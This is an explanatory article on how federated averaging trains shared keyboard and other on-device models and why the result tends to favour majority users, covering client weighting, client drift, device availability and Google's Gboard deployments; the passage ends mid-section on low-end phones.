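# Federated averaging and minority users: how shared on-device models come to favour the majority

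## Federated averaging and the users it learns from

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), along with the broader term *federated learning*, named after the "loose federation" of devices that do the training.

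A participant in this kind of training is a *client*, normally a phone and its owner. Each client sends an *update*, and everyone gets back the same set of parameters, the *shared model*. This model has to serve people whose data differ, and an average leans towards whoever supplies most of its input. *Minority users* are people whose data or preferences differ from those that dominate the average. They need not belong to a demographic minority. For example, a chemist who types compound names all day is probably a minority user on most keyboards.

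### One round on a phone keyboard

The usual example is a keyboard's next-word model, which offers a few likely words each time the user finishes one. Typing produces its own training labels, because the next word the user types is the correct answer to the model's prediction. Typed text also includes messages and passwords that few people would want copied to a data centre, and it is quite different from Wikipedia and other text that companies can collect freely.

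Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's first production system. A phone checks in with the server only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi, so that training doesn't slow the phone or use its owner's data allowance. The server picks a few hundred of the phones that have checked in. It typically picks 130% of the number it needs, because 6% to 10% drop out on average and it does not wait for the slowest.

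Each chosen phone downloads the current parameters and trains on its own stored text. It takes a small batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the model's error on that batch, and moves on to the next. This method, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network. The phone may go through all its stored text several times before it sends back its result, and each time through is called a local pass.

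The server then takes a weighted average of the results. Client $k$ gets the weight $n_k/n$, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that client and $n$ is the total across all clients in the average. Suppose three phones hold 500, 300 and 200 examples, and local training sets a parameter to 0.8 on the first, 0.6 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The new shared value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.60, far from the 0.1 that suited the third phone's owner. The next round starts from this shared value, mostly with other phones.

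An early next-word model for Gboard, Google's keyboard app, trained for 3,000 such rounds over five days. Bonawitz and colleagues report that it had about 1.4 million parameters and trained on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its top-1 recall (roughly, how often the first suggestion is the word the user wants) was 16.4%, compared with 13.0% for an older model built on counts of short word sequences.

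FedAvg does so much of the work on the phone because sending parameters back and forth is slow, while an idle phone has computing power to spare. McMahan and colleagues measured the reduction in communication in a simulation with 10 million public social-media posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients. With 200 clients per round, FedAvg reached 10.5% next-word accuracy in 35 rounds. A simpler method, in which each client sends one shift computed from all its data, needed 820 rounds. The gain came from taking many small steps within a single pass over each client's data; five passes did slightly worse than one.

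### What the average minimises

The weights follow from a choice about what the shared model should be good at. Write $w$ for the parameters and $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the word the person actually typed. With $K$ clients, and $P_k$ for the set of examples on client $k$, FedAvg aims to minimise

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),\qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in P_k}\ell_i(w).$$

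Here $F_k$ is client $k$'s own average loss, and $f$ is the weighted sum of those averages. Substituting the second expression into the first cancels $n_k$, so $f$ is the average loss over every example on every phone. The objective therefore gives equal weight to each sentence rather than to each person. Ordinary training on the same text in a data centre would minimise the same objective, so the tilt towards heavy typists is not peculiar to federated training.

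The local steps are. If every client took one step of size $\eta$, using all its examples at once, the weighted average of the results would be

$$w-\eta\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\nabla F_k(w)=w-\eta\nabla f(w),$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. That is the same step that training on the pooled text would take. After the first local step, though, each phone is computing its gradients at a different point, one that its own data have already pulled it towards, and the equality no longer holds. It also needs every device to be equally likely to take part and finish, a condition that Bonawitz and colleagues concede their system may not meet.

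Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can work when they start from the same point, as all clients in a FedAvg round do. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks from a shared starting point and found that their average performed better than either network. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random points.

They also tested the method on *heterogeneous data* ("non-IID" in the technical literature), whose distribution differs from client to client. In the most extreme version, most clients held images of only two of the ten digits. With five local passes and batches of ten, one network took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when the images were shuffled evenly among clients. On Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, training was faster on the natural split, taking 41 rounds compared with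 192 for the shuffled one. They attributed this to a few roles having many lines. In each case they measured accuracy on one common test set. The results are good evidence that the shared model can still learn from heterogeneous data, but accuracy on a common test set cannot show which clients the model works badly for.

### Many phones or a few institutions

Hospitals and banks can run the same algorithm, with one institution as each client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) calls this *cross-silo* training and calls the version with phones *cross-device*. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 clients. They are nearly always online, and the server can identify each one and call on it in every round. Cross-device training can involve up to ten billion clients, but only a fraction are available at any moment. The server cannot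 address a particular phone, and each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model.

Having hospitals as clients changes who can be a minority user. A hospital rarely misses a training round because a device isn't plugged in. But one hospital holds the records of thousands of patients, so a badly served group may be scattered across all the clients without making up most of the data at any of them. A method that ensures good overall performance for every client could still miss that group.

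Most practical experience with federated learning comes from phones. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between institutions and found that adoption remains limited for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm, such as trust, contracts and privacy law.

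### Deployment, and what "federated" now means

Gboard, Google's keyboard, was one of the earliest large users of federated averaging. It had over a billion installs in 2018, when *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) described using the method to improve the keyboard's search suggestions. Google trains a separate next-word model for each language and country. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the populations for these models range from 0.83 million devices for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. Separate models keep typists in Lisbon from being outnumbered by typists in São Paulo, but someone in Lisbon who mixes Portuguese with Cape Verdean Creole is still in a minority among the people whose typing trains Portugal's model.

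Apple's federated system began with speech recognition and did not initially use FedAvg. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how phones tried different settings of about 30 parameters, which controlled how the recogniser adapted to the phone owner's contacts and vocabulary, and reported how well each setting did. The server then chose what to try next. Apple later added FedAvg and used it for the keyboard's language models and for the model that detects the assistant's trigger phrase.

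Keeping text on the phone does not by itself keep it secret, because an update can give away the data behind it. In a simple model with separate parameters for each word, as McMahan and colleagues point out, the parameters that change reveal exactly which words the owner typed. Engineers have three main tools against this:

- *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of many clients' updates without seeing any single one.
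- *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that the trained model would come out nearly the same with or without any one user's data, which engineers obtain by limiting the size of each update and adding random noise.
- A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is protected server hardware that runs only approved code and hides the data inside it from the server's own operator.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gboard had the first two tools in production by 2023. Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model. Both tools also affect how well the model can serve unusual users.

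TEEs led Google to redefine federated learning. Kairouz and colleagues' 2019 definition required that raw data stay on the client, "not exchanged or transferred". Daly, Eichner and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024). Under their definition, clients in a complete federated system control their data, which programs may use it, and how far those programs must anonymise the results, regardless of where the computation happens. Their reasons were largely practical. Phones could not reliably train models with more than roughly 10 to 20 million parameters, and it was difficult to coordinate rounds across millions of unreliable devices.

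Google has since built such a system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that encrypt their training examples and upload them to a server, where TEEs decrypt the data and train the model. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can obtain the decryption keys. An English keyboard model took three weeks to train this way instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, it matched the existing model on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions.

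So the 2016 description, in which text never leaves the phone, no longer covers everything that Google calls federated learning. The new system still trains in rounds, each on data from a cohort of 6,500 devices, and still produces one shared model for the whole population, though it reaches more of the available devices than the old one did.

### Three ways to be in the minority

A group can have little weight in the average because it has few members, because its members produce little data, or because their phones are seldom available for training. These causes are separate, and a remedy for one can fail to address the others, though people who write about federated learning often group them under "heterogeneity".

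In a hypothetical population of 100 users, 80 have 100 examples each and the other 20 write differently, perhaps in another dialect. If those 20 also have 100 examples each and are available just as often, they have 20% of the weight, the same as their share of the users. If they type less and have only 25 examples each, they contribute 500 of the 8,500 examples, and their weight falls to 5.9%. Their weight also falls to 5.9% if they have 100 examples each but their phones are available only a quarter as often, because on average five of them then take part for every 80 of the others.

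| The twenty minority users | Weight when examples count ($n_k/n$) | Weight when every phone counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples each, equally available | 20% | 20% |
| 25 examples each, equally available | 5.9% | 20% |
| 100 examples each, available a quarter as often | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 25 examples each, available a quarter as often | 1.5% | 5.9% |

The right-hand column is closer to what Gboard now does. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues deployed, each phone shortens its update if it exceeds a maximum length, and the server adds up the updates and divides by the number of phones, without weighting them by $n_k$. Light typists should regain some influence from this, but probably not the full 20%, because a phone with 100 examples still takes about four times as many local steps as a phone with 25 and will tend to send a longer update, up to the limit. Equal weighting also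 does not help people whose phones do not take part in training.

McMahan and colleagues anticipated the availability problem. They noted that speakers of American English will probably plug in their phones at different times from speakers of British English, so which users are available is related to how they write. They considered the problem beyond the scope of their paper and ran their experiments on clients drawn at random from a fixed set.

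How much worse the model will be for the twenty users depends on how far their data differ from everyone else's and on whether one set of parameters can fit both. These weights don't measure that. If the twenty wrote just like the other eighty, they could have 1.5% of the weight and lose nothing, because the majority's updates would already be the ones they needed.

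## Why an average of updates follows the majority

A model with a single parameter is enough to show most of what averaging does when groups of users disagree.

### One parameter and two groups

Suppose that setting the parameter $w$ to 0 suits 90% of users best and setting it to 1 suits the other 10%. Everyone has the same number of examples, and a user's loss is the squared distance between $w$ and the value that suits them. The average loss is

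$$f(w)=0.9\,w^2+0.1\,(w-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w=0.1$. There each majority user loses 0.01 and each minority user loses 0.81. At $w=0.5$ everyone would lose 0.25, but the average would rise from 0.09 to 0.25, so an algorithm that minimises the average moves away from the even split.

The minority does have some influence, because squared distance penalises large misses heavily, which puts the optimum at 0.1 rather than 0. With a different loss, such as plain distance, it might have none. Raising $w$ slightly above 0 would then increase the loss for each of the nine users by exactly as much as it reduced the loss for the tenth, so the optimum would stay at 0. This would be true even for a minority of 49%.

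Training on pooled data would also produce 0.1, since it minimises the same objective. In this example, therefore, federated averaging does not cause the problem.

### Long local training hides how much people care

Now suppose the wrong value is a nuisance to most people but makes the feature nearly useless to the 10%, so the minority's loss is $9(w-1)^2$, with nine times the curvature of the majority's. The average loss becomes $0.9\,w^2+0.9\,(w-1)^2$. Both groups now have equal weight despite their different sizes, so the minimum moves to 0.5.

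Federated averaging can leave this out completely. If every phone trains until it fits its own data perfectly, the majority's phones all return 0, the minority's all return 1, and the server computes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The factor of nine has no effect on this result, because each phone sends back the point where its training ended, and the curvature of its loss affected only how quickly it got there.

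With a single local step per round, the factor survives. For a step of size $\eta$, a majority phone changes $w$ by $-2\eta w$ and a minority phone changes it by $18\eta(1-w)$. The weighted average of the two is $1.8\eta(1-2w)$, which is zero at $w=0.5$, the true optimum. As the number of local steps grows, the minority's phones get close to 1 early in the round and then hardly move, while the majority's phones are still on their way to 0. With $\tau$ steps on every phone, the shared value settles at

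$$w^*=\frac{0.1\,\bigl(1-(1-18\eta)^{\tau}\bigr)}{0.9\,\bigl(1-(1-2\eta)^{\tau}\bigr)+0.1\,\bigl(1-(1-18\eta)^{\tau}\bigr)}.$$

For $\eta=0.01$ this gives:

| Local steps per round | Shared value | Loss of a majority user | Loss of a minority user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.01 | 7.3 |

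This is usually called *client drift*. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, trace it to the later local steps, which the phones compute from different points. An early analysis, *SCAFFOLD* (2019), proved that drift can make FedAvg slower than ordinary gradient descent even when every client takes part and uses all its data at every step. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) shows that, much as in the example, FedAvg moves the shared model towards the weighted average of the clients' own optima, which may not minimise the average loss.

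For quadratic losses like these, the theory is fairly complete. According to *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021), the end point misses the true optimum by an amount of order $\eta(\tau-1)$, which is zero for one local step. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) shows that local training amounts to ordinary training on a "surrogate" loss, a distorted version of the real one. Charles (2021) shows in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* that settings that bring the surrogate closer to the true loss also make it slower to minimise. Engineers can limit drift by using fewer or smaller local steps, or by shrinking the steps as training goes on, but training then takes more rounds, as it did with the one-step method in McMahan and colleagues' social-media simulation. Neural networks do not have quadratic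 losses, so the formula above is a guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size on a real keyboard.

Drift doesn't always hurt the minority. If the majority has the steeper loss instead, and the average loss is $8.1\,w^2+0.1\,(w-1)^2$, the optimum is about 0.012. Averaging fully trained models still gives 0.1, which is better for the minority than the true optimum. When both groups' losses have equal curvature, drift doesn't change the end point. Drift hurts the group with the stronger preference, and whether that is usually the minority is an empirical question.

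### Extra steps for heavy users

So far every phone has taken the same number of steps, but in FedAvg the number grows in proportion to a phone's examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what this does to the objective. If client $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the data and takes $\tau_k$ steps, then for small step sizes FedAvg converges to the minimum of an average in which that client's weight is

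$$\frac{p_k\tau_k}{\sum_j p_j\tau_j}.$$

Both $p_k$ and $\tau_k$ are proportional to the number of examples, so a client's effective weight is proportional to the square of that number. In the earlier population of 80 users with 100 examples each and 20 light typists with 25 each, the light typists hold 5.9% of the examples, but their effective weight is 20 × 25² out of 80 × 100² + 20 × 25², or 1.5%. Gboard gives every phone equal weight, which removes the effect of $p_k$ but not of $\tau_k$. This raises the light typists' effective weight to about 5.9%, or somewhat more if the cap on update length shortens the heavy typists' updates.

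In a simulation with 30 clients taking between 1 and 96 local steps, the same paper found that more rounds did not eliminate the model's distance from the true optimum. The distortion weakens when phones train locally for so long that additional steps barely change their models, but drift is also greatest at that point.

### Updates that point in opposite directions

In the earlier example with equal curvature, suppose the shared model starts at 0.5. One local step moves the models on the majority's phones down and those on the minority's phones up by the same distance. The weighted average goes down, so the minority's loss rises even though its own phones took part in the round. The shared model stops moving at 0.1, where the minority's updates are still nine times as long as the majority's but the two sets cancel exactly in the weighted average. Sun and Tao point out that gradients can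 be large and cancel at a good optimum, so disagreement between updates is not in itself a sign that training has gone wrong.

With millions of parameters, unlike with one, there is often a step that helps both groups, but the average update can still miss it. *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) defines a client's update $g_i$ as conflicting with the combined update $g$ when their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is negative ($\langle g_i,g\rangle<0$). A client's update points roughly in the direction that lowers the client's own loss, so when the two updates conflict, a small step along the combined update will probably raise that loss.

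Suppose two clients with equal weight send the updates (−5, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is (−2, 1), and its inner product with the second client's update is −2 + 1 = −1. The step makes the second client worse off, although a step along (0, 1) would have improved the model for both. The first client's update decides the direction because it is much larger in the parameter on which the two disagree. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, identify the combination of conflict and a large difference in length as a cause of unfairness. They concede that conflict alone seems not to be harmful, since the plain average lowers the average loss. Heavy users' longer updates are one source of such differences, and a client absent from a round in effect sends an update of length zero.

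The *CRAFT* experiments show how uneven the result can be. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 1,000 simulated clients with very different mixes of classes. The shared model from FedAvg averaged 35.6% accuracy, with 72.7% for the best-served tenth of clients and 1.5% for the worst-served tenth. On handwritten characters, accuracy was 77.6% for the best-served tenth and 30.5% for the worst-served tenth.

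When Wang, Liu and Thuerey replaced the average with a rule that removes conflicts between updates, still producing one shared model, the worst-served tenth on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.9% and the best-served to 100%. Both ends improved, so the original gap can't have come mainly from a forced trade-off between clients with incompatible needs. It is less clear that conflict caused the whole gap, because the new rule also carries over the direction of the previous round, and FedAvg's 35.6% is so low for this task that its model had barely learned it.

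### One suggestion or three

Even perfect training can leave a minority with nothing on the screen. Suppose that after a certain phrase 90% of users type one word and 10% type another, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which kind of user is typing. The standard loss for word prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that the person typed. If the model gives the majority's word probability $q$ and the minority's word the rest, the average loss is

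$$-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q),$$

and its minimum is at $q=0.9$. The model is then *well calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies.

A keyboard that shows one suggestion will show the most probable word, which is the majority's, so minority users never see their word after this phrase. The result would be the same if the split were 51 to 49. A keyboard with three slots can show both words, but if the majority's 90% is divided evenly among three words, each has probability 0.3 and they fill all three slots, leaving out the minority's word.

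In this case the shared model has learned exactly how common the minority's word is, but the keyboard doesn't display it. On a one-slot keyboard, giving minority users more weight in training would change nothing until their word passed 50%, and then the majority would lose its word instead. Adding a slot helps, and so does ranking words according to who is typing. The measured gap between the groups also depends on the metric. Top-1 recall, which Google reported for its early Gboard model, is 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority in this context, while recall over three suggestions could show no difference.

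### When one model can serve both groups

The examples so far assume that the model cannot distinguish between the groups, but often it can. When someone has typed half a sentence in Cape Verdean Creole, those words are the best available evidence about the next one.

To add this to the one-parameter example, let $g$ be 1 for inputs from the minority and 0 for all others, and let the model's output be $a+bg$. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the loss is zero for everyone, whatever the sizes of the groups. Client drift does no lasting harm in this model, because all clients share an optimum and local training leaves the shared model unchanged once it gets there.

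Being outnumbered still slows learning for the minority. Only the minority's phones change $b$, and the server gives their changes a weight of 0.1. If both parameters start at zero and every phone fits its own data fully in each round, $b$ closes only about 5% of its remaining distance to 1 per round. After 20 rounds it has reached about 0.62. The majority's predictions are nearly perfect by then, so an engineer who watches only the average loss might well stop training.

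Kairouz and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify heterogeneous data. In some cases, the inputs differ but the right answer for a given input is the same for everyone, as when people write the same letters at different slants. One shared model may be appropriate for these cases. In other cases, the same input has different right answers for different people, as in next-word prediction, which varies by person and region. Some form of personalisation may then be essential. Keyboard data will have both kinds of difference, because a few words of context reveal the dialect in some sentences but not in others.

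An early experiment with an artificial minority shows that a shared model can be much less accurate for the minority even when the groups don't disagree about the correct labels. In *WAFFLe*, Hao, Mehta and colleagues (2020) divided the MNIST images of handwritten digits among 120 clients, 100 with only odd digits and 20 with only even digits. Each client had two digits and the same number of images. After 100 rounds of FedAvg, the shared model correctly classified 96.6% of the odd-digit clients' test images and 67.4% of the even-digit clients', a gap of 29.2 percentage points. Similar splits gave gaps of 21.7 points for pictures of clothing and 35.2 points for CIFAR-10.

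The two groups' needs did not conflict, because a handwritten 4 is a 4 for every client and the image itself shows which group it came from. The network also had enough capacity, since FedAvg averaged 94.5% on the same architecture in another run where each client had two digits but all ten digits were equally common. The even-digit clients had too few examples and took part in too few rounds. The server drew 12 clients at random per round, so about one round in ten would have included no even-digit client, and every update in such a round trained the network as if even digits did not occur. That may also be why the gap varied so much between runs, with a spread of about 12 points. When Hao and colleagues let clients use partly different models, the gap fell to about 2 points. They did not train a network on the pooled images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of scarce data from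 that of client drift.

A larger, pretrained model can leave clients with little data further behind the average. Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, tested this on news articles in four topics, divided among ten clients so unevenly that one had 118 of the 120,000 training examples and another had 34,742. With a small network of 2.7 million parameters, the worst-served client's accuracy was 32.2 points below the average. With a pretrained language model of 66 million parameters, under 1% of which changed in training, the gap was 50.1 points. The larger model's average accuracy passed 75% by the fifth round, when the worst-served client was still at 2%.

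On a second dataset, of tweets, the order reversed, with gaps of 63.2 points for the small network and 43.1 for the large one. The comparison is also rough, because each result comes from a single random seed and the small network made five local passes per round while the large one made one. On less extreme splits of the news data, both models had gaps below 6 points. The safest reading is that pretraining does not reliably prevent poor results for a client with almost no data. The experiment doesn't establish that larger models are worse for minorities.

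### What pooled training would change

Moving everyone's data to a data centre would leave several of these causes in place. The objective would still be an average over examples, a keyboard with one suggestion slot would still show the majority's word, and some minorities would still have few examples. The gradient on pooled text would still be an average of the same conflicting gradients. A small model would still have little room for rare patterns, though federated training contributes to this indirectly, because training on phones limits the model's size.

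Pooling the data would remove client drift and the extra weight that heavy users get from taking more training steps. It would also end the dependence on which phones are charging at night. To find out how much these effects matter, someone has to train the same model on the same data twice, once with pooled data and once with federated averaging.

In *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters on top of a frozen language model, using data in eight languages. The model had two billion parameters. They trained the adapter either on all the data together or by FedAvg with eight clients. Every language had the same amount of training data and every client had the same weight, so no language was in a numerical minority. The languages differed in how much text the model had seen before the experiment.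 The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much a generated answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Languages | Before training | Pooled data | FedAvg, one language per client | FedAvg, mostly mixed clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, German | 0.231 | 0.278 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Catalan, Danish | 0.184 | 0.246 | 0.213 | 0.229 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Basque | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.149 | 0.173 |

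FedAvg with one-language clients performed worse than pooled training, by 0.027 for the best-resourced languages and 0.040 for the least-resourced ones. Mixing the languages within each client recovered part of the loss in every row, and the most in the last. Sant and colleagues suggest client drift as the explanation, which fits because mixing makes the clients more alike without changing the total data.

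Two facts weaken the case that federated training especially harms the weaker languages. First, under FedAvg with one-language clients, Serbian, Croatian and Basque kept 58% of the gain that pooled training made over the starting model, while English, Spanish and German kept 43%. Second, the pooled run lasted about 183,000 optimisation steps and the FedAvg run only 11,200. Training stopped when a client's results on held-out data stopped improving, so drift may have caused the short run, but the stopping rule also allowed less time without improvement in the federated runs. As the paper notes, Weller and colleagues found in 2022 that federated fine-tuning of pretrained multilingual models came close to pooled training even with clients divided by language.

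The evidence on demographic groups in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The study used celebrity photographs and US census records, with the census data split among 51 clients from different places, each with 1,000 training records. It measured the gap between groups as the largest difference in how often the model gave a positive prediction to people with the same true outcome. For predicting income, the gap between racial groups was 0.514 with FedAvg and 0.478 with pooled data, and the gap between the sexes was 0.198 with FedAvg and 0.177 with pooled data. For predicting health coverage, FedAvg had the smaller gaps, for example 0.161 against 0.170 between racial groups.

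Across the seven comparisons, FedAvg had the larger gap in three, the smaller gap in three and an equal gap in one. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Chang and Shokri conclude that the algorithm itself adds bias, but their results support this only for some tasks. In *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021) reach a firmer result on a narrower question. They find that when engineers build a group-fairness requirement into training, methods based on FedAvg face a strictly worse trade-off between fairness and performance than the same kind of training on pooled data.

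The largest increase in Chang and Shokri's comparison, from 0.222 to 0.264, came from the photographs, which they divided among the clients at random. Those clients had similar data, so differences between them probably do not explain the increase.

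## Which devices get into the average

A phone has to pass several checks before the server includes it in a round's average. If it fails any of them, it contributes nothing to that round, however much its owner types.

### The checks before averaging

Whether a phone passes the first checks depends mostly on its owner. In Google's system, the phone must be idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, with enough battery, and its owner must not have opted out. The phone must also hold eligible data, which for a Japanese keyboard model presumably means text the owner typed in Japanese.

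The remaining checks are whether the server selects a phone and whether the phone returns its update on time. *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues, 2021) simulates a server that waits 20 seconds for phones to check in, draws a limited number of them at random and sets a deadline for their updates. If too few phones meet the deadline, the server discards the whole round, including the updates that did arrive.

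These chances multiply. Let $a_k$ be the share of rounds in which phone $k$ is available, $s_k$ the chance that the server then picks it, and $c_k$ the chance that it finishes in time. Over many rounds, the phone's weight in FedAvg is roughly proportional to

$$n_k\,a_k\,s_k\,c_k.$$

An old phone that is available half as often as a newer one and misses a fifth of its deadlines gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the weight of a newer phone that holds the same amount of text and never misses a deadline. Gboard's equal weighting removes only $n_k$ from the product that determines a phone's weight. If any of the other factors is zero, the phone's weight is zero, and a method that multiplies the influence of badly served clients cannot help its owner.

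A server could in principle keep a list of phones that have not yet taken part and call on them first. Abdelmoniem and colleagues think such schemes are unlikely to spread, because a federated server is not supposed to use information that identifies users. In Google's older system, a phone that had contributed to a Gboard model had to wait for a set period, six days in one case, before it could contribute again. The rule was meant to protect privacy, but it was also a partial substitute for such a list because it limited how far the most available phones could dominate.

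### Google's figures for a Japanese keyboard model

Daly and colleagues (2026) report figures from Google's older system, in which phones did the training themselves. The system trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices per round. In that time the server detected 35.5 million different devices that were on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged.

| What happened to the device | Devices | Share of available devices |
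|---|---|---|
| Contributed at least once | 8.5 million | 23.9% |
| Received work but never finished it | 6.5 million | 18.3% |
| Never received any work | 20.5 million | 57.7% |

Limited capacity explains only part of this. The 3,000 rounds had room for 19.5 million contributions. If all 35.5 million devices had been equally likely to fill each place, about 15 million would have contributed at least once. In fact, 8.5 million did, an average of 2.3 times each.

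Daly and colleagues explain that the older system favoured devices that were available more often, or at times when few others were. Each round has a fixed number of places, so a waiting phone is more likely to get one when fewer phones are waiting. If a million phones are waiting at three in the morning and only 50,000 at three in the afternoon, a phone's chance is 20 times as high in an afternoon round. A night-shift worker who charges a phone during the day could therefore end up with more weight in the average than a typical user. But a phone that seldom meets the conditions for taking part, at any hour, is still likely to be left out.

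Most of the 6.5 million devices that never finished were interrupted, for example when the owner unplugged the phone. Each of the 6.5 million failed at least once, and 19.5 million attempts succeeded, so at least a quarter of all attempts failed. Bonawitz and colleagues had reported drop-out rates of only 6% to 10% in 2019.

The successor system, which trains inside TEEs, separates data collection from training. A phone now uploads its encrypted examples instead of the results of local training, so it needs to be available only briefly. For the Japanese model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and then used all of them, so it did not favour any of the devices that had uploaded. Interruptions rarely stopped an upload, and the vast majority of available devices that did not upload had no eligible data.

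That is more than twice as many contributors as before. Dividing 17.8 million by 35.5 million would not measure coverage, because the larger number built up over 38 days and the uploads over six. Given the finding about eligible data, some of the 20.5 million devices in the older figures that never received work may have had nothing to train on. If so, the server's choices excluded fewer usable phones than the table suggests.

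The new system still has a cut-off, because the program cannot use uploads that arrive after training starts. The program has to finish before the keys that decrypt the uploads expire, after 30 days in the paper's example, so each extra day of collection leaves one day less for training. Someone who connects to Wi-Fi once a fortnight could easily miss a six-day window.

Daly and colleagues do not break down coverage or accuracy by dialect, region, phone price or any other grouping, so we don't know whether the added devices belong to people the old model served badly. Their live test doesn't answer this either, because it used an English model rather than the Japanese one and they report only averages. If a new model made 2% of users type 5% faster and did nothing for the rest, average speed would rise by only 0.1%.

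### Does it matter who is missing?

If the phones that take part are a fair sample of all phones, leaving out the rest mainly wastes data. It harms a minority when the owners of the missing phones tend to write differently from those whose phones take part, as McMahan and colleagues suspected might happen with speakers of British and American English.

In the first large study of the question, *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) recorded when 136,000 phones were charging, locked and on Wi-Fi over one week. The data came from a keyboard app whose users lived mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The researchers then simulated federated training twice, once with phones that followed these records and had realistic speeds, and once with identical phones that were always available.

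When phones were modelled realistically, the most active 30% did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% when every phone was always available. The model took between 6 and 24 hours to reach its target accuracy, and by then more than 30% of phones had still not taken part. On average, 11.6% of the chosen phones failed in each round. Of the failures caused by interruptions, 46% happened because the owner picked up the phone, 37% because the owner unplugged it, and most of the rest because the network changed.

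Yang and colleagues also separated the effects of owners' habits from those of hardware. Slow hardware caused most of the failures, but habits caused most of the bias in who took part. On text from the app's own users, habits lowered accuracy by 9.5%, compared with 0.4% for differences in hardware.

The abstract lists "undermined fairness" among the consequences, but the results for plain FedAvg give that claim little support. Average next-word accuracy on the app's text fell from 8.15% to 7.47%. It barely changed for the worst-served tenth of phones, from 2.33% to 2.27%, and fell from 13.5% to 12.3% for the best-served tenth. The spread of accuracy across phones narrowed slightly. On handwritten characters, accuracy for the worst-served tenth stayed at 61.1%. Stronger evidence comes from a method meant to remedy unfairness by giving more weight to clients with high losses. It reduced the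 variance in accuracy on the app's text by 10.5% when every phone was always available, but by only 3.7% under realistic conditions.

The effect may be small partly because the simulation usually assigned phone records to clients at random, which removes any link between when people charge their phones and what they write. For the app's own text, the researchers could also match each user's phone record to that user's writing, but this made little difference to overall accuracy. This is weak evidence against the suspicion about dialects, since overall accuracy could stay almost the same even if it fell for a small group.

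Abdelmoniem and colleagues tested about 1,500 configurations with the same simulator and phone records. They found that differences in hardware usually harmed average accuracy more, while differences in availability harmed fairness more. Their conclusion about fairness looks less favourable than Yang and colleagues' figures partly because they measured fairness differently. Their index compares the spread of accuracy with its average, so it can worsen even when accuracy falls by the same amount for everyone.

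### Cheap phones and rare phones

Hardware is easier to link to social groups than charging habits are, because cheap phones tend to belong to poorer people. Slow phones also delay a training round, and *FjORD* (Horváth, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual responses. Developers either drop low-end phones from training or shrink the model until the slowest phone can train it, which makes the model less accurate for everyone.

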